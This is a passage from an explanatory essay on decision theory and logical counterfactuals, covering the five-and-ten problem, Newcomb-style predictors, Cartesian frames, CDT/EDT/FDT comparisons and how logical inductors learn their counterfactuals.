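This is the easy alternative that Benson-Tilsen mentions for his model. It works there because he assumes that any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff. Line 3 meets this condition, since it pays whoever takes the note. But suppose the universe read the agent's code and paid a $20 bonus to programs under five lines long. The payoff for taking the $5 would then depend on which program took it, and a bare variable has no code for the universe to read.

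The substitution also loses track of copies. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a robot:

```
def universe():
    return payoff(agent(), robot())
```

The robot runs a copy of the agent's code with the variables renamed. Defecting looks better if we replace only the call to `agent()` with a variable, but cooperating looks better if we also replace the robot's call to the copy with the same variable. A search of the listing for `agent` will find only the first call.

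An agent that proves theorems about its own output can recognize a copy of itself, but the same kind of reasoning also leads it to spurious proofs. Replacing the agent with a variable prevents those proofs, but it also removes the agent's ability to recognize copies. The modeler then has to list every place where the agent's choice matters, and mistakes in that list can make the answer wrong.

### Choosing the action node

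A causal graph keeps the agent in the model. In the graph code → note → payout, intervening to select the $5 note gives a payout of $5. Soares and Fallenstein describe getting such a graph from an accurate model of the world by lowering its resolution until a single node represents the agent's action. This does not specify which physical parts belong in that node.

For Emmy, it could be the neurons that fire when she makes up her mind, the muscles in her arm, or her hand closing on a note. If her body works properly, each of these gives $5 for the $5 note. They can give different answers when something may go wrong in between. Consider again the agent that takes the wrong note when a cosmic ray hits it, and then pays $1,000 in hospital. Suppose the ray strikes 60% of the time. The expected payoffs are:

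| Node we set | $100 | $1 |
|---|---|---|
| The note the agent ends up with | −$500.00 | −$599.00 |
| The note the agent tries to take | −$559.40 | −$539.60 |

If we set the first node, taking the $100 comes out best. If we set the second, the agent should try for the $1 and rely on the ray. Setting the second gives better advice, because the agent controls only what it tries to do. But the modeler has to know where the agent's control ends before drawing the graph.

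Soares and Fallenstein expect the boundary between agent and environment to be hardest to draw in cases such as an agent distributing itself across several machines. The level at which the model describes actions also matters. If an agent acts by producing text, the action node could represent its words or their meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the words "choice 1" can amount to different actions in different situations.

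After choosing the action node, we still need to know what stays fixed when we change it. Nisan's forum post *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* (2018) considers someone who guesses heads before a coin lands tails. If they had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. But we could also describe the situation with a variable for whether the guess and the coin differ. If we hold that variable fixed and change the guess, the coin lands heads.

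The program takes the $10 note, the payout is $10, and the difference between them is zero. If we change the note to the $5 and hold the difference fixed, the payout is $5. If we hold the payout fixed instead, the $5 note pays $10. A record of the program's past runs gives no reason to prefer either answer, since the program took the $10 every time. We prefer the first because line 3 computes the payout from the note, much as the power supply in Wentworth's circuits determines whether the voltage or the current stays fixed.

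Nisan worries about logical uncertainty, where we may have nothing like line 3 to consult. Logical induction gives us probabilities for combinations of mathematical sentences but doesn't give us a causal model of them. Nisan therefore wants a "thin" concept of counterfactuals that allows both answers.

Garrabrant raises another difficulty in the AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). Whenever an agent decides by modeling the consequences of its actions, the model is an abstract copy of those consequences, and he thinks Pearl's graphs don't work well when some variables are abstract copies of others. In the listing, `value[10]` is such a copy of the payout. It comes before the choice and the payout comes after, so the payout can't be its cause. The two match because `value[10]` represents the payout, and an arrow from cause to effect doesn't express that relation.

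### Forgetting which agent one is

After an intervention on the note, the graph combines code that computes 10 with a $5 note. Chris Leong, another LessWrong writer, calls such mixtures decision counterfactuals in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019). They are like a story in which someone is the kind of person who defects until the moment of decision, then magically cooperates. Leong would rather start from raw counterfactuals, altered models that are consistent throughout.

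On this view, intervention is a shortcut. There is usually some consistent history in which the agent takes the other action and gets the payoff that the intervention gives, but filling in that history would take a lot of work. The shortcut fails when a consistent history would also have to change something that affects the payoff, such as an earlier prediction of the agent's choice.

If an agent has perfect information about itself and its world, only one action is consistent with what it knows. Leong's solution is to erase some of that information until several consistent models remain. For the two notes, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is

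5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p,

which is highest when p = 0, so it takes the $10. Every value of p describes a possible agent, so no contradiction arises. The agent also doesn't need epsilon-exploration, in which an agent takes each action with some small probability so that it can observe the results.

The agent has to forget that it wants money. If it remembered, it could infer that p is 0 and would again have only one consistent model. Leong distinguishes asking which decision maximizes utility from asking which decision maximizes utility for a utility maximizer. The second question is trivial here, because a utility maximizer can only take the $10. Leong thinks the agent loses nothing by forgetting its goal, because it can rank the values of p without believing that it is a maximizer.

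But the agent must not forget line 3, or taking the $5 might pay any amount. Leong compares the proposal with shminux's idea, published the year before, that logical counterfactuals are low-resolution models, with some of the detail left out. According to Leong, the difference is that one should forget specific information that doesn't affect the outcome, not just add noise. In the notes, noise spread evenly over the whole model would blur line 3 as much as it blurred the agent.

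But the claim that some information doesn't affect the outcome is itself a counterfactual. If the agent's goal doesn't affect what the $5 pays, then the $5 would have paid the same if the agent had wanted something else. We can check this case by reading line 3. In general, though, Leong's method seems to need some counterfactuals before it can produce others.

Two complications show how much depends on what the agent forgets:

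- Suppose that an agent that takes the $5 then has to choose between nothing and another $20. If it has forgotten its goal, it can't tell whether taking the $5 leads to $5 or $25 in total. Leong's remedy for a similar case is to compare policies that cover every decision at once. The best policy here is to take the $5 and then the $20.
- Suppose the payoff depends on how long the program runs as well as on its output. An agent that remembers only p has forgotten something that matters. It needs to consider each combination of output and running time. Leong still regards such a problem as fair in a limited sense if some program can work out all the payoffs and then either stop at once or wait, whichever pays more.

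Leong also describes the method in FDT's terms. If the agent's function f returns one action and we want to know about another, we look for a similar function that returns the other action and substitute it everywhere f was operating. This is close to Taylor's policy-dependent source code. Leong leaves open which similarities count. For the notes it doesn't matter, since we could reverse the comparison on line 8 or replace the program with `return 5`, and either program would get $5. The choice would matter in the universe where short programs earn a bonus.

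Leong argues for treating counterfactuals as part of an agent's model, using a game in which two people each choose A or B. A predictor knows that both will choose A if each is told either that the other will choose A or that the other will make the same choice. Someone told the first fact should treat the other's choice as fixed, while someone told the second should expect it to match whatever they choose. If each person is told a different fact, they will disagree about whether their choices are linked, and each will be right given what they know. Leong concludes that logical counterfactuals are more about one's knowledge of the world than about the world itself.

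*Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals* (2022) proposes a similar rule, under which a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if and only if it is consistent with what the agent currently knows and believes. An agent that has not yet worked out that it will take the $10 can therefore consider taking the $5 without forgetting anything. Once it works this out, the counterfactual is no longer valid, and the agent is in the same position as Leong's agent at the start. The rule is also permissive, since an agent that has not read line 3 may consider it possible that the $10 pays nothing.

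By the end of 2019, Leong had come to doubt the word "erasure" because of a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see whether the box contains the million. The predictor put the million there only if the agent would take just that box on seeing the money. An agent that sees the million is therefore certain to take one box, and has nothing to decide. Leong had recommended forgetting that the box is full, but later thought that people who discuss the problem weaken this fact instead of deleting it. They assume that either the agent sees a full box or the predictor simulates the agent seeing one. Leong thought that social convention, not mathematics, makes it seem more natural to erase or relax one assumption than another.

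One commenter answered with a short program for the agent and the predictor, in which taking both boxes was a consistent outcome, and asked Leong which part was wrong. Leong replied that the program might be correct as a program, but one would still have to justify it as a representation of the problem. The commenter is right that code removes the ambiguity of an English description, but it doesn't settle everything. The listing in the notes is completely precise, and someone still has to decide what to change in it to get a world where the program takes the $5.

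### Tables of options and environments

A formal framework for such choices comes from Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*. Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W has three parts: a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that assigns a world in W to every pair of an option and an environment. In symbols,

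C = (A, E, ·), where · : A × E → W.

We can write a frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment. For the two notes, suppose the agent is unsure whether the universe pays what the note is worth or pays $20 for the $5 note. If we describe worlds only by the payout, W contains $5, $10 and $20, and the frame is:

| | Pays what the note is worth | Pays $20 for the $5 note |
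|---|---|---|
| Take the $5 | $5 | $20 |
| Take the $10 | $10 | $10 |

Each column gives a payoff for every option, so each column is a complete `what_if`. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, which presents his original version of the theory, Garrabrant suggests thinking of the environment as the agent's uncertainty about the set of counterfactuals, or about "what the world is as a function of my behavior". He describes the rows as possible ways the agent can choose to be, rather than as actions, so a row can represent a whole policy or even a different program.

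The same set of worlds allows many frames. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma there are four worlds, which we can label with the agent's move followed by the twin's, using C for cooperate and D for defect. Here are three frames over those worlds:

One twin as the agent:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | CC | CD |
| Defect | DC | DD |

The algorithm that both twins run:

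| | Only environment |
|---|---|
| Cooperate | CC |
| Defect | DD |

Both twins as a team:

| | Only environment |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | CC |
| Only the second twin defects | CD |
| Only the first twin defects | DC |
| Both defect | DD |

In the first frame, the agent is one twin and the other twin is the environment, so defecting is better in both columns. The second frame has only one environment, and cooperating is better. In the third, the agent controls both moves separately, and the best row for the first twin is DC. These three frames match the ways of dividing the twins into McCarthy and Hayes's automata.

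Garrabrant and colleagues define operations that turn one frame into another. Committing deletes rows, because the agent gives up some of its options. If the team commits to making matching moves, we get the frame for the shared algorithm. Externalizing transfers part of the agent's choice to the environment. If we externalize the second twin's move, the team's frame becomes the frame for one twin. Assuming deletes columns, as when one twin assumes that the other will cooperate.

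With these operations, we can say exactly how two descriptions of the same situation differ, but the operations don't determine which description to use. Anyone who thinks the agent should cooperate can use the second frame, and anyone who thinks it should defect can use the first.

How much detail the worlds include is a further choice. In one of their examples, an agent either asks for chocolate or doesn't. There are four environments, because the available fruit may be oranges or apples and there may or may not be chocolate. If the worlds record which snack the agent gets, the table needs four columns. If they record only how much the agent enjoys the snack, 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, the columns for oranges and apples become identical and the table needs only two.

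Coarse worlds also hide the problem of the untaken action in the choice between the two notes. If a world is just a payout, we can write "$5" in the top left cell. If a world includes the agent's full code, the same cell has to contain a world in which the code returns 5, and we have to specify that code.

The definition doesn't require the entries to be sensible either. It requires only a function, so a table with $5 for taking the $5 and $0 for taking the $10 is also a Cartesian frame. The framework assumes that the agent can freely choose among its options, and it is a tool for working with sets of options that someone has already specified. It doesn't yet include probabilities for the environments, so it can't express the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as future work.

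### Who separates the agent from the world?

Demski and Garrabrant argued that a person who describes a decision problem from outside has already solved most of it by separating the agent from the world. The variable, the action node and the table row each require this separation. Leong's erasure method requires it too. The agent only has to forget things about itself, but the method starts from a causal model that already identifies the agent. Leong counts this as an advantage, because nobody has to find the links between processes by starting from the atoms of the universe.

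For the two notes, the counterfactuals are easy to construct. The agent appears only in line 2, and any reasonable way of cutting it out gives $5 for one note and $10 for the other, because the payout depends only on which note the agent takes. With the twins, the recommendation depends on how the agent is cut out. *Embedded Agency* gives a reason to expect such cases. An environment sufficiently larger than the agent may contain other copies of it, and then the agent has no well-defined output channel to cut.

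One reply is that the agent's designer can be the outsider and decide in advance what counts as its action, just as the author of the listing decided that the world calls `agent()` once. This works as long as the world stays the way the designer pictured it. If the agent later copies itself to a second machine, a graph with a node only for the first machine's output will represent the copy as part of the environment. The agent and its copy would then defect against each other, and each would get 1 point instead of 2. To avoid this, the designer has to foresee the copying, or the agent has to be able to redraw its boundary, perhaps by learning from experience.

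## What changes when others can predict the agent?

If an agent copies itself to a second machine, a designer who allowed only for the first machine has left out something that depends on the agent's choice. A predictor creates the same difficulty without any copying, because she may find out what the agent will do by running its code herself. Here is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor of this kind:

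```
1   def universe():
2       predicted = agent()
3       opaque = 1000000 if predicted == "one box" else 0
4       taken = agent()
5       if taken == "one box":
6           return opaque
7       return opaque + 1000
```

Line 2 is the prediction and line 4 is the choice. The agent is a fixed program, so both calls return the same answer. The universe pays $1,000,000 to a program that takes one box and $1,000 to a program that takes both. CDT, EDT and FDT all use this description, but each alters it differently to represent an action.

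### Three ways to alter the same program

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the three theories as rules for building hypothetical versions of a world model, which differ only in what the model records and how the agent alters it. Applied to the listing, the rules are:

- CDT overwrites line 4 and leaves line 2 alone, because the choice can't cause an earlier prediction.
- FDT overwrites both calls, because both are the output of the same program.
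- EDT overwrites nothing. Among the runs the agent still thinks possible, it keeps those in which line 4 returns the action in question, and in all of them line 2 returned the same thing.

Now suppose the predictor is right only 99% of the time, and consider the twin Prisoner's Dilemma as well, with the same payoffs as before. Let p be the agent's probability that its twin cooperates and q its probability that the opaque box is full. If the agent isn't yet certain of its own choice, the expected payoffs are:

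| | Cooperate | Defect | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 2 | 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | 2p | 2p + 1 | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
| FDT | 2 | 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The $11,000 is the expected value of a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000. CDT recommends defecting and taking both boxes whatever the values of p and q, because defecting is always one point better and taking both boxes is always $1,000 better.

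Causal decision theorists often argue that taking both boxes dominates taking one, meaning that it is better whatever the box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every rule for building hypotheticals has its own version of dominance. If we hold fixed the match between prediction and choice, instead of the contents of the box, switching from one box to both makes the agent poorer. So the dominance argument works only if we already accept CDT's counterfactuals.

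### Subjunctive dependence

FDT needs to determine which parts of the world change along with the agent's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relationship subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both depends subjunctively on that function. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and have no common history. A predictor with a good model of the agent is like the second calculator.

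If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator shows, her note causally depends on the calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a special case of subjunctive dependence. But if her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not subjunctively dependent, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

EDT ignores this distinction, although it agrees with FDT throughout the table. The two theories disagree about a blackmail letter. A rumor says that an agent's house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and works out how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

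- There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
- There are termites, and the agent will not pay.

The agent receives the letter, which explains this rule. Given the letter, if the agent pays, there are no termites and it loses $1,000, but if it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. So EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't remove termites.

FDT also recommends refusing. The predictor computes what the agent will do, so whether it sends the letter depends on the agent's decision function, but whether there are termites does not. If the probability of termites is t, an agent that would pay expects to lose 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t) dollars, and an agent that would refuse expects to lose 1,000,000t. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT's hypotheticals preserve too many correlations and CDT's preserve too few.

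### One diagram, two interventions

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw Newcomb's problem so that one diagram can supply both CDT's counterfactuals and FDT's. A mechanised causal graph gives each ordinary variable a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its inputs. The mechanism behind an act is the agent's policy. If we leave out the mechanism behind the payoff, the graph is:

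```
     policy -------> prediction rule
       |                    |
       v                    v
      act               prediction
         \                /
          v              v
               payoff
```

We can intervene on the act or on the policy. Setting the act to "one box" deletes the arrow from the policy to the act and leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Setting the policy to "take one box" affects the payoff through both the prediction and the act, and taking one box is then worth $990,000. Neither intervention sends anything back in time, because the policy already existed when the predictor studied it.

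For the twins, we also have to decide what it means to set the agent's policy. MacDermott and colleagues imagine a compiler that turns the same source code into a policy for each twin. On a physical reading, setting the agent's policy changes only what the compiler produced for the agent. The twin keeps its original policy, so defecting is better. On a logical reading, setting the policy changes how that source code compiles everywhere, so the twin's policy changes too and cooperating is better.

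The choice between act and policy matters again in the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see whether the box contains the million. The predictor fills the box only if she expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. Once the agent sees the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes. Agents that follow either theory therefore find the box full only 1% of the time and average $11,000. An agent that would take one box on seeing it full, and both boxes otherwise, averages $990,010. To choose that way, an agent has to evaluate whole policies without first taking account of what it sees, as UDT does.

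| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with a visible million | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT: set the act | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Set the policy, read physically | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT: set the policy, read logically | One box | One box | Cooperate |

FDT therefore combines two separate ideas: choosing a policy before taking account of any observation, and reading dependence logically. MacDermott and colleagues see an "epistemic problem" in the logical reading. We could in principle learn the effects of an act or a physical policy by assigning acts or policies at random to similar agents and recording what happens, but nobody can yet describe an experiment that would reveal the effects of a logical intervention.

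Their graph also depends on whose choice it represents. They draw it from one agent's point of view, with an arrow from that agent's policy to its twin's. A graph drawn for the twin would presumably have the arrow reversed. A realist would have to explain how both graphs can describe the same pair of machines.

### A sale that costs the buyer money

Causal decision theorists often say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, and that those who take both boxes do as well as they can with what the predictor left them. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where that defense works less well, because the agent can walk away without losing anything. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely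 to be right.

Whichever box the buyer chooses contains money only if the seller mispredicted his choice, so his expected gain is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT and FDT recommend buying nothing.

CDT starts from his beliefs about what she has already done. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Then box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is one half or more. By CDT's calculation, buying that box has an expected profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying a box.

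Once he has paid, the buyer agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty, and he wishes he had bought the other one. CDT's counterfactual about the other box is quite accurate, since that box contains $3 at least 75% of the time, and anyone can check by opening it. But such counterfactuals don't help him choose, because she has probably left empty whichever box he chooses. The five-and-ten agent went wrong by undervaluing the note it didn't take, whereas the box the buyer doesn't take really is better. He loses money because he treats her prediction as independent of his choice.

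Oesterheld and Conitzer also make the expected loss certain. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT treats his own Tuesday purchase as a future event to predict, and expects to lose $0.25 on it. CDT therefore recommends paying the $0.20, although he could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

### What a causal decision theorist can say

The seller only has to predict the buyer's choice slightly better than chance. If she guesses the box correctly 51% of the time, a prize of $2.02 is enough to make a CDT agent buy at an expected loss. A causal decision theorist could reply that a rational buyer would be unpredictable, but people are often more predictable than this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by predicting its opponents. After about 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61% more often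 than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

The buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict, if he had one. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box it values most, and the seller can also leave both boxes empty for buyers she expects to toss a coin.

Another answer is that such cases are too rare to matter. According to the forum post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, most everyday situations said to resemble Newcomb's problem don't, because what people already know about themselves removes the correlation between their choice and the rest of the situation. This may be true of people, but programs are easier to predict, and the seller has a financial reason to create such cases.

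A causal decision theorist can also accept the loss and argue that the buyer made the best choice given his beliefs, since nothing he did could change what was already in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this implausible because the buyer could have kept his dollar.

A more modest answer keeps CDT's counterfactuals and changes the buyer's beliefs. Instead of one probability for each prediction, he could have a range, including some probabilities on which box 1 is probably empty and some on which box 2 is. If he judges each option by the least favorable probabilities in the range, buying either box looks like a loss, so he buys nothing. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better whatever the probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this as a possible repair, though they call the sale a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. If the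 repair works, the sale counts only against combining CDT's counterfactuals with a single exact probability for each possibility.

### The Co-operation Game

All these calculations assume that it is clear which events depend on the agent's choice. This is less clear in the two-player game that Leong uses to argue that counterfactuals belong to an agent's model. In the original version, from the forum post *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, each player chooses A or B and gets 10 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 is going to choose A, and Player 2 hears either that both players will make the same choice or that Player 1 will choose A.

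If Player 2 hears that the players' choices will match, the possible outcomes are that both choose A or both choose B. If Player 2 hears that Player 1 will choose A, Player 1's choice is fixed, and Player 2 can either choose A too or not. In both cases Player 2 compares 10 with 0 and chooses A, so both statements are true.

The two situations differ physically only in what Player 2 hears. Yet Player 1's choice varies with Player 2's in only one of the two sets of counterfactuals. If this dependence were a fact about the two players, one of the models would have to be wrong, even though each fits everything Player 2 knows.

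A realist could answer by changing the payoffs to those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Player 1's code is `return cooperate`. If Player 2 hears that Player 1 will cooperate, it defects and gets 3. If it hears that they will match, it cooperates and gets 2. The statement that they will match is then true, but only because Player 2 believed it, much as a spurious counterfactual is true only because the agent acts on it. Player 2 gets one point less because it treated Player 1's choice as dependent on its own when it wasn't. In Leong's version, the mistake doesn't lower Player 2's payoff because both models recommend A.

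This answer relies on reading Player 1's code, which shows that Player 1 would cooperate whatever Player 2 did. Leong could reply that the code is just more information, and that adding it to Player 2's model changes what depends on what. That seems right, but it means some models of the dependence are better than others, as Wentworth said of models of a circuit.

One reader of the post thought the puzzle came from describing two games as one. In game theory, a game consists of the players' options and payoffs. If the players are bound to make the same choice, the outcomes in which their choices differ are no longer part of the game, though it still sounds like the same game in everyday language. On this view, there is no further fact about which decision theory is correct.

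### Does a predictor put logic into the world?

Soares thinks that dependence on an algorithm can be part of how the world works. In the MIRI exchange that includes the cosmic ray example, he argues that once a universe contains accurate predictors, the behavior of the algorithm they predict can determine its future. An agent therefore does better if it takes into account the world's "global logical structure" as well as its causal structure.

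*Cheating Death in Damascus* takes its title from a dilemma in which a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city Death predicted he would choose. If the man expects to flee, causal decision theory (CDT) implies that he would be safer in Damascus, and if he expects to stay, that he would be safer in Aleppo. He knows that he can't escape, but under CDT he evaluates each city as though he could.

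As with the twins, Soares doesn't object to imagining the impossible. He asks "which impossibilities are the right ones to imagine", and thinks CDT imagines the wrong ones when there is an accurate predictor.

The other participant in the exchange, whom MIRI does not name, suspected that many problems with perfect predictors are inconsistent, and that ordinary game theory would give the right answers to properly specified versions. Soares replied that the blackmail letter example works just as well with a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

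A good predictor's guesses match the agent's choices because she computes what the agent computes. Both the match and the reason for it are facts about the world. But it doesn't directly follow that we should keep the match when we imagine the agent choosing differently. CDT accepts both facts but holds the prediction fixed when it considers a different choice, so the match breaks.

If we do keep the match, we also have to decide how far the change spreads. The forum post *how counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* asks what an agent should imagine when it considers defecting. Perhaps only exact clones and detailed simulations of it would defect too, or perhaps every agent that reasons the same way would, including early humans, who might then have died out.

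### Schwarz on supposing the impossible

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives objections from his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He thinks nobody has a good account of the logical counterfactuals that FDT depends on. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something impossible and accept whatever follows. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

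He also doubts that an agent could assign coherent probabilities under such a supposition. The agent would presumably remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. It would then violate the laws of probability by being certain of the axioms but not of everything that follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's also covers FDT. The theorem derives expected utility maximization from simpler conditions on preferences and beliefs. Schwarz doubts that it covers FDT, because it requires coherent probabilities.

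Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians already reason comfortably about claims that may be impossible. An FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's guess would change if the agent's algorithm gave a different output.

They also say that CDT itself involves imagining impossible things, and compare changing the act but not the decision function to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for a sum that is still 7,336. Schwarz denies this, saying that when we suppose someone takes one box, we also suppose that their decision function recommends one box. If the predictor is fallible, this is possible, because she may have guessed wrong. The reply is less convincing for the listing at the start of this section, where the prediction is a call to the agent's own program and the two calls return the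 same answer in every run.

Schwarz disputes the claim that FDT makes people richer. He says that among people who can already see the million, those who take both boxes do better. FDT's followers do better only if we also count how their way of deciding affects the choices they face. Even then, he thinks there are exceptions. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and his father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he leads a much worse life than a follower of CDT in his position. A reader objected that the story is inconsistent if the father was certain to decide as the son does, and Schwarz answered that he meant only that it was likely.

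He also asks why the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is true of many possible agents. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered supposing that the agent used a different decision function. They rejected this because the predictor predicts the agent's actual function, so the agent would still have to imagine the predictor getting that function's output wrong. But if the agent had been a different kind of agent all along, the predictor would have studied that agent and predicted it correctly, as in Taylor's policy-dependent source code. This avoids the contradiction in Newcomb's problem. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, however, "I am the kind of agent who defects" leaves open whether the other machine would also have been running a different program.

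## Can an agent learn its counterfactuals from experience?

Theorists disagree about what else would change if an agent acted differently. An agent that faces the same choice many times could try to find out by sometimes acting differently and recording what happens. `what_if(5)` would then return what the agent received the times it took the $5.

### Taking the other note now and then

Suppose the agent chooses between the two notes every day. It keeps an average of what each note has paid and takes the note with the higher average. If it starts out believing that the $10 note pays nothing, it takes the $5 note on the first day and every day after that. All its records are accurate, but it never learns what the $10 note pays. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which is about agents that learn from rewards, states the general difficulty that an agent can learn to predict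 the results of its own behavior without learning the value of "counterfactual actions that it does not take".

Epsilon-exploration removes this obstacle. Suppose each day the agent has a 1% chance of taking the $10 and a 1% chance of taking the $5, whatever its averages are. After about a hundred days, it will probably have taken the $10 by chance and corrected its average. From then on it takes the $10, except about one day in a hundred when it explores by taking the $5. This costs it 5 cents a day on average.

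The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Suppose it explores on a schedule it knows, taking the $10 on every hundredth day. It could then believe that the $10 pays $10 on those days and nothing on all others, and every observation would fit this belief because it never takes the $10 on the other days. *Embedded Agency* gives this reason and a logical one. An agent that can work out that it isn't about to explore may also be able to work out which note it will take, and then spurious proofs about the other note become possible again. To deal with both problems, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that is too sure which action it will take should take a different one.

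### The security guard

Their own example shows that exploration can still teach the wrong lesson. An agent that explores at random applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants somebody who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it, and she is a very good judge of character, or perhaps she can read the agent's source code.

Suppose the agent gets the job and then steals something through random exploration. The interviewer may not have been able to foresee this, or she may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. So the agent profits from the theft and records that stealing is profitable. But if it made a habit of stealing, she would see this in its code and wouldn't hire it.

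The random theft changed what the agent did on one day but not its character, so its reputation stayed the same. The agent had evaluated an intervention on the act, as CDT does, but it needed to know the effect of a policy.

### Beliefs as market prices

So far, the agent has only kept averages. A more capable learner would also generalize from what it has proved and observed. The best-developed theory of such a learner is logical induction. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe the learner as a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The learner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly establishes which sentences are true. The learner is a logical inductor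 if no trader that runs in a reasonable time (formally, polynomial time) can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. A trader could profit from any pattern that a fast program could spot, so the prices must eventually reflect it. For example, if there is no quick way to guess the distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to a given distant digit being 7. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard.

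A logical inductor can therefore be uncertain about what its own code will return, even though that is a fact of arithmetic. An agent in the five-and-ten problem seems to need exactly this uncertainty.

### The trader who never has to pay

However, Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that such an agent can take the $5 forever. His agent faces the problem once a day. Its payoff U is 0.5 for taking the $5 and 1 for taking the $10. It takes the $5 if its expected payoff is higher given that it takes the $5 than given that it takes the $10. Otherwise it takes the $10.

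The agent gets these two expectations from conditional contracts in the market. A contract on the payoff given that the agent takes the $10 pays the actual payoff if the agent takes the $10. If the agent takes the $5, the contract is void and everyone gets their money back. Now suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth.

1. The trader uses its wealth to hold the expected payoff of the $5 at about 0.5 and the expected payoff of the $10 at about 0.
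2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5.
3. The bets on the $5 were accurate, so the trader loses nothing on them.
4. The bets on the $10 were wildly wrong, but they are void, so the trader loses nothing on them either.
5. The next day, the trader still has its money and does the same again.

A trader that knew the $10 pays 1 could not profit from this, because its contracts would be void as well. The market rewards accurate beliefs only about actions the agent takes. Garrabrant regards spurious proofs as another case of the same problem.

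One reader asked whether the wealthy trader was a fair example, and whether the market could bring in new traders who would keep the probability of each action above some minimum. Sam Eisenstat replied that this would not make the wealthy trader lose money. That trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, even if the market expects it to. He also defended the example as a worst case, which is often all that anyone can analyze because the detailed behavior of logical inductors is hard to work out.

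Eisenstat pointed out that this case has another solution. The agent can prove "if A = 10 then U = 1" from the code. If the market has to give probability 1 to whatever has been proved, the expected payoff given that the agent takes the $10 has to be 1, as long as the agent gives taking it a nonzero probability. (This requirement causes trouble in a problem called Troll Bridge, which *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* discusses.) But Garrabrant meant the two notes to stand for problems in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience.

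The other remedy is exploration. Garrabrant's version, which he compares to the chicken rule, makes the agent take the $5 whenever its probability of doing so falls below ε, and likewise for the $10. The bad trader then loses money each time the agent takes the $10, and the agent eventually takes the $5 on at most about a fraction ε of days. Garrabrant is not satisfied with this, because an agent that makes many decisions might do something disastrous if it takes every bad action with probability ε. Benson-Tilsen has described a scheme for training logical inductors on counterfactuals, but expects that it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" too.

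### Exploring in front of a predictor

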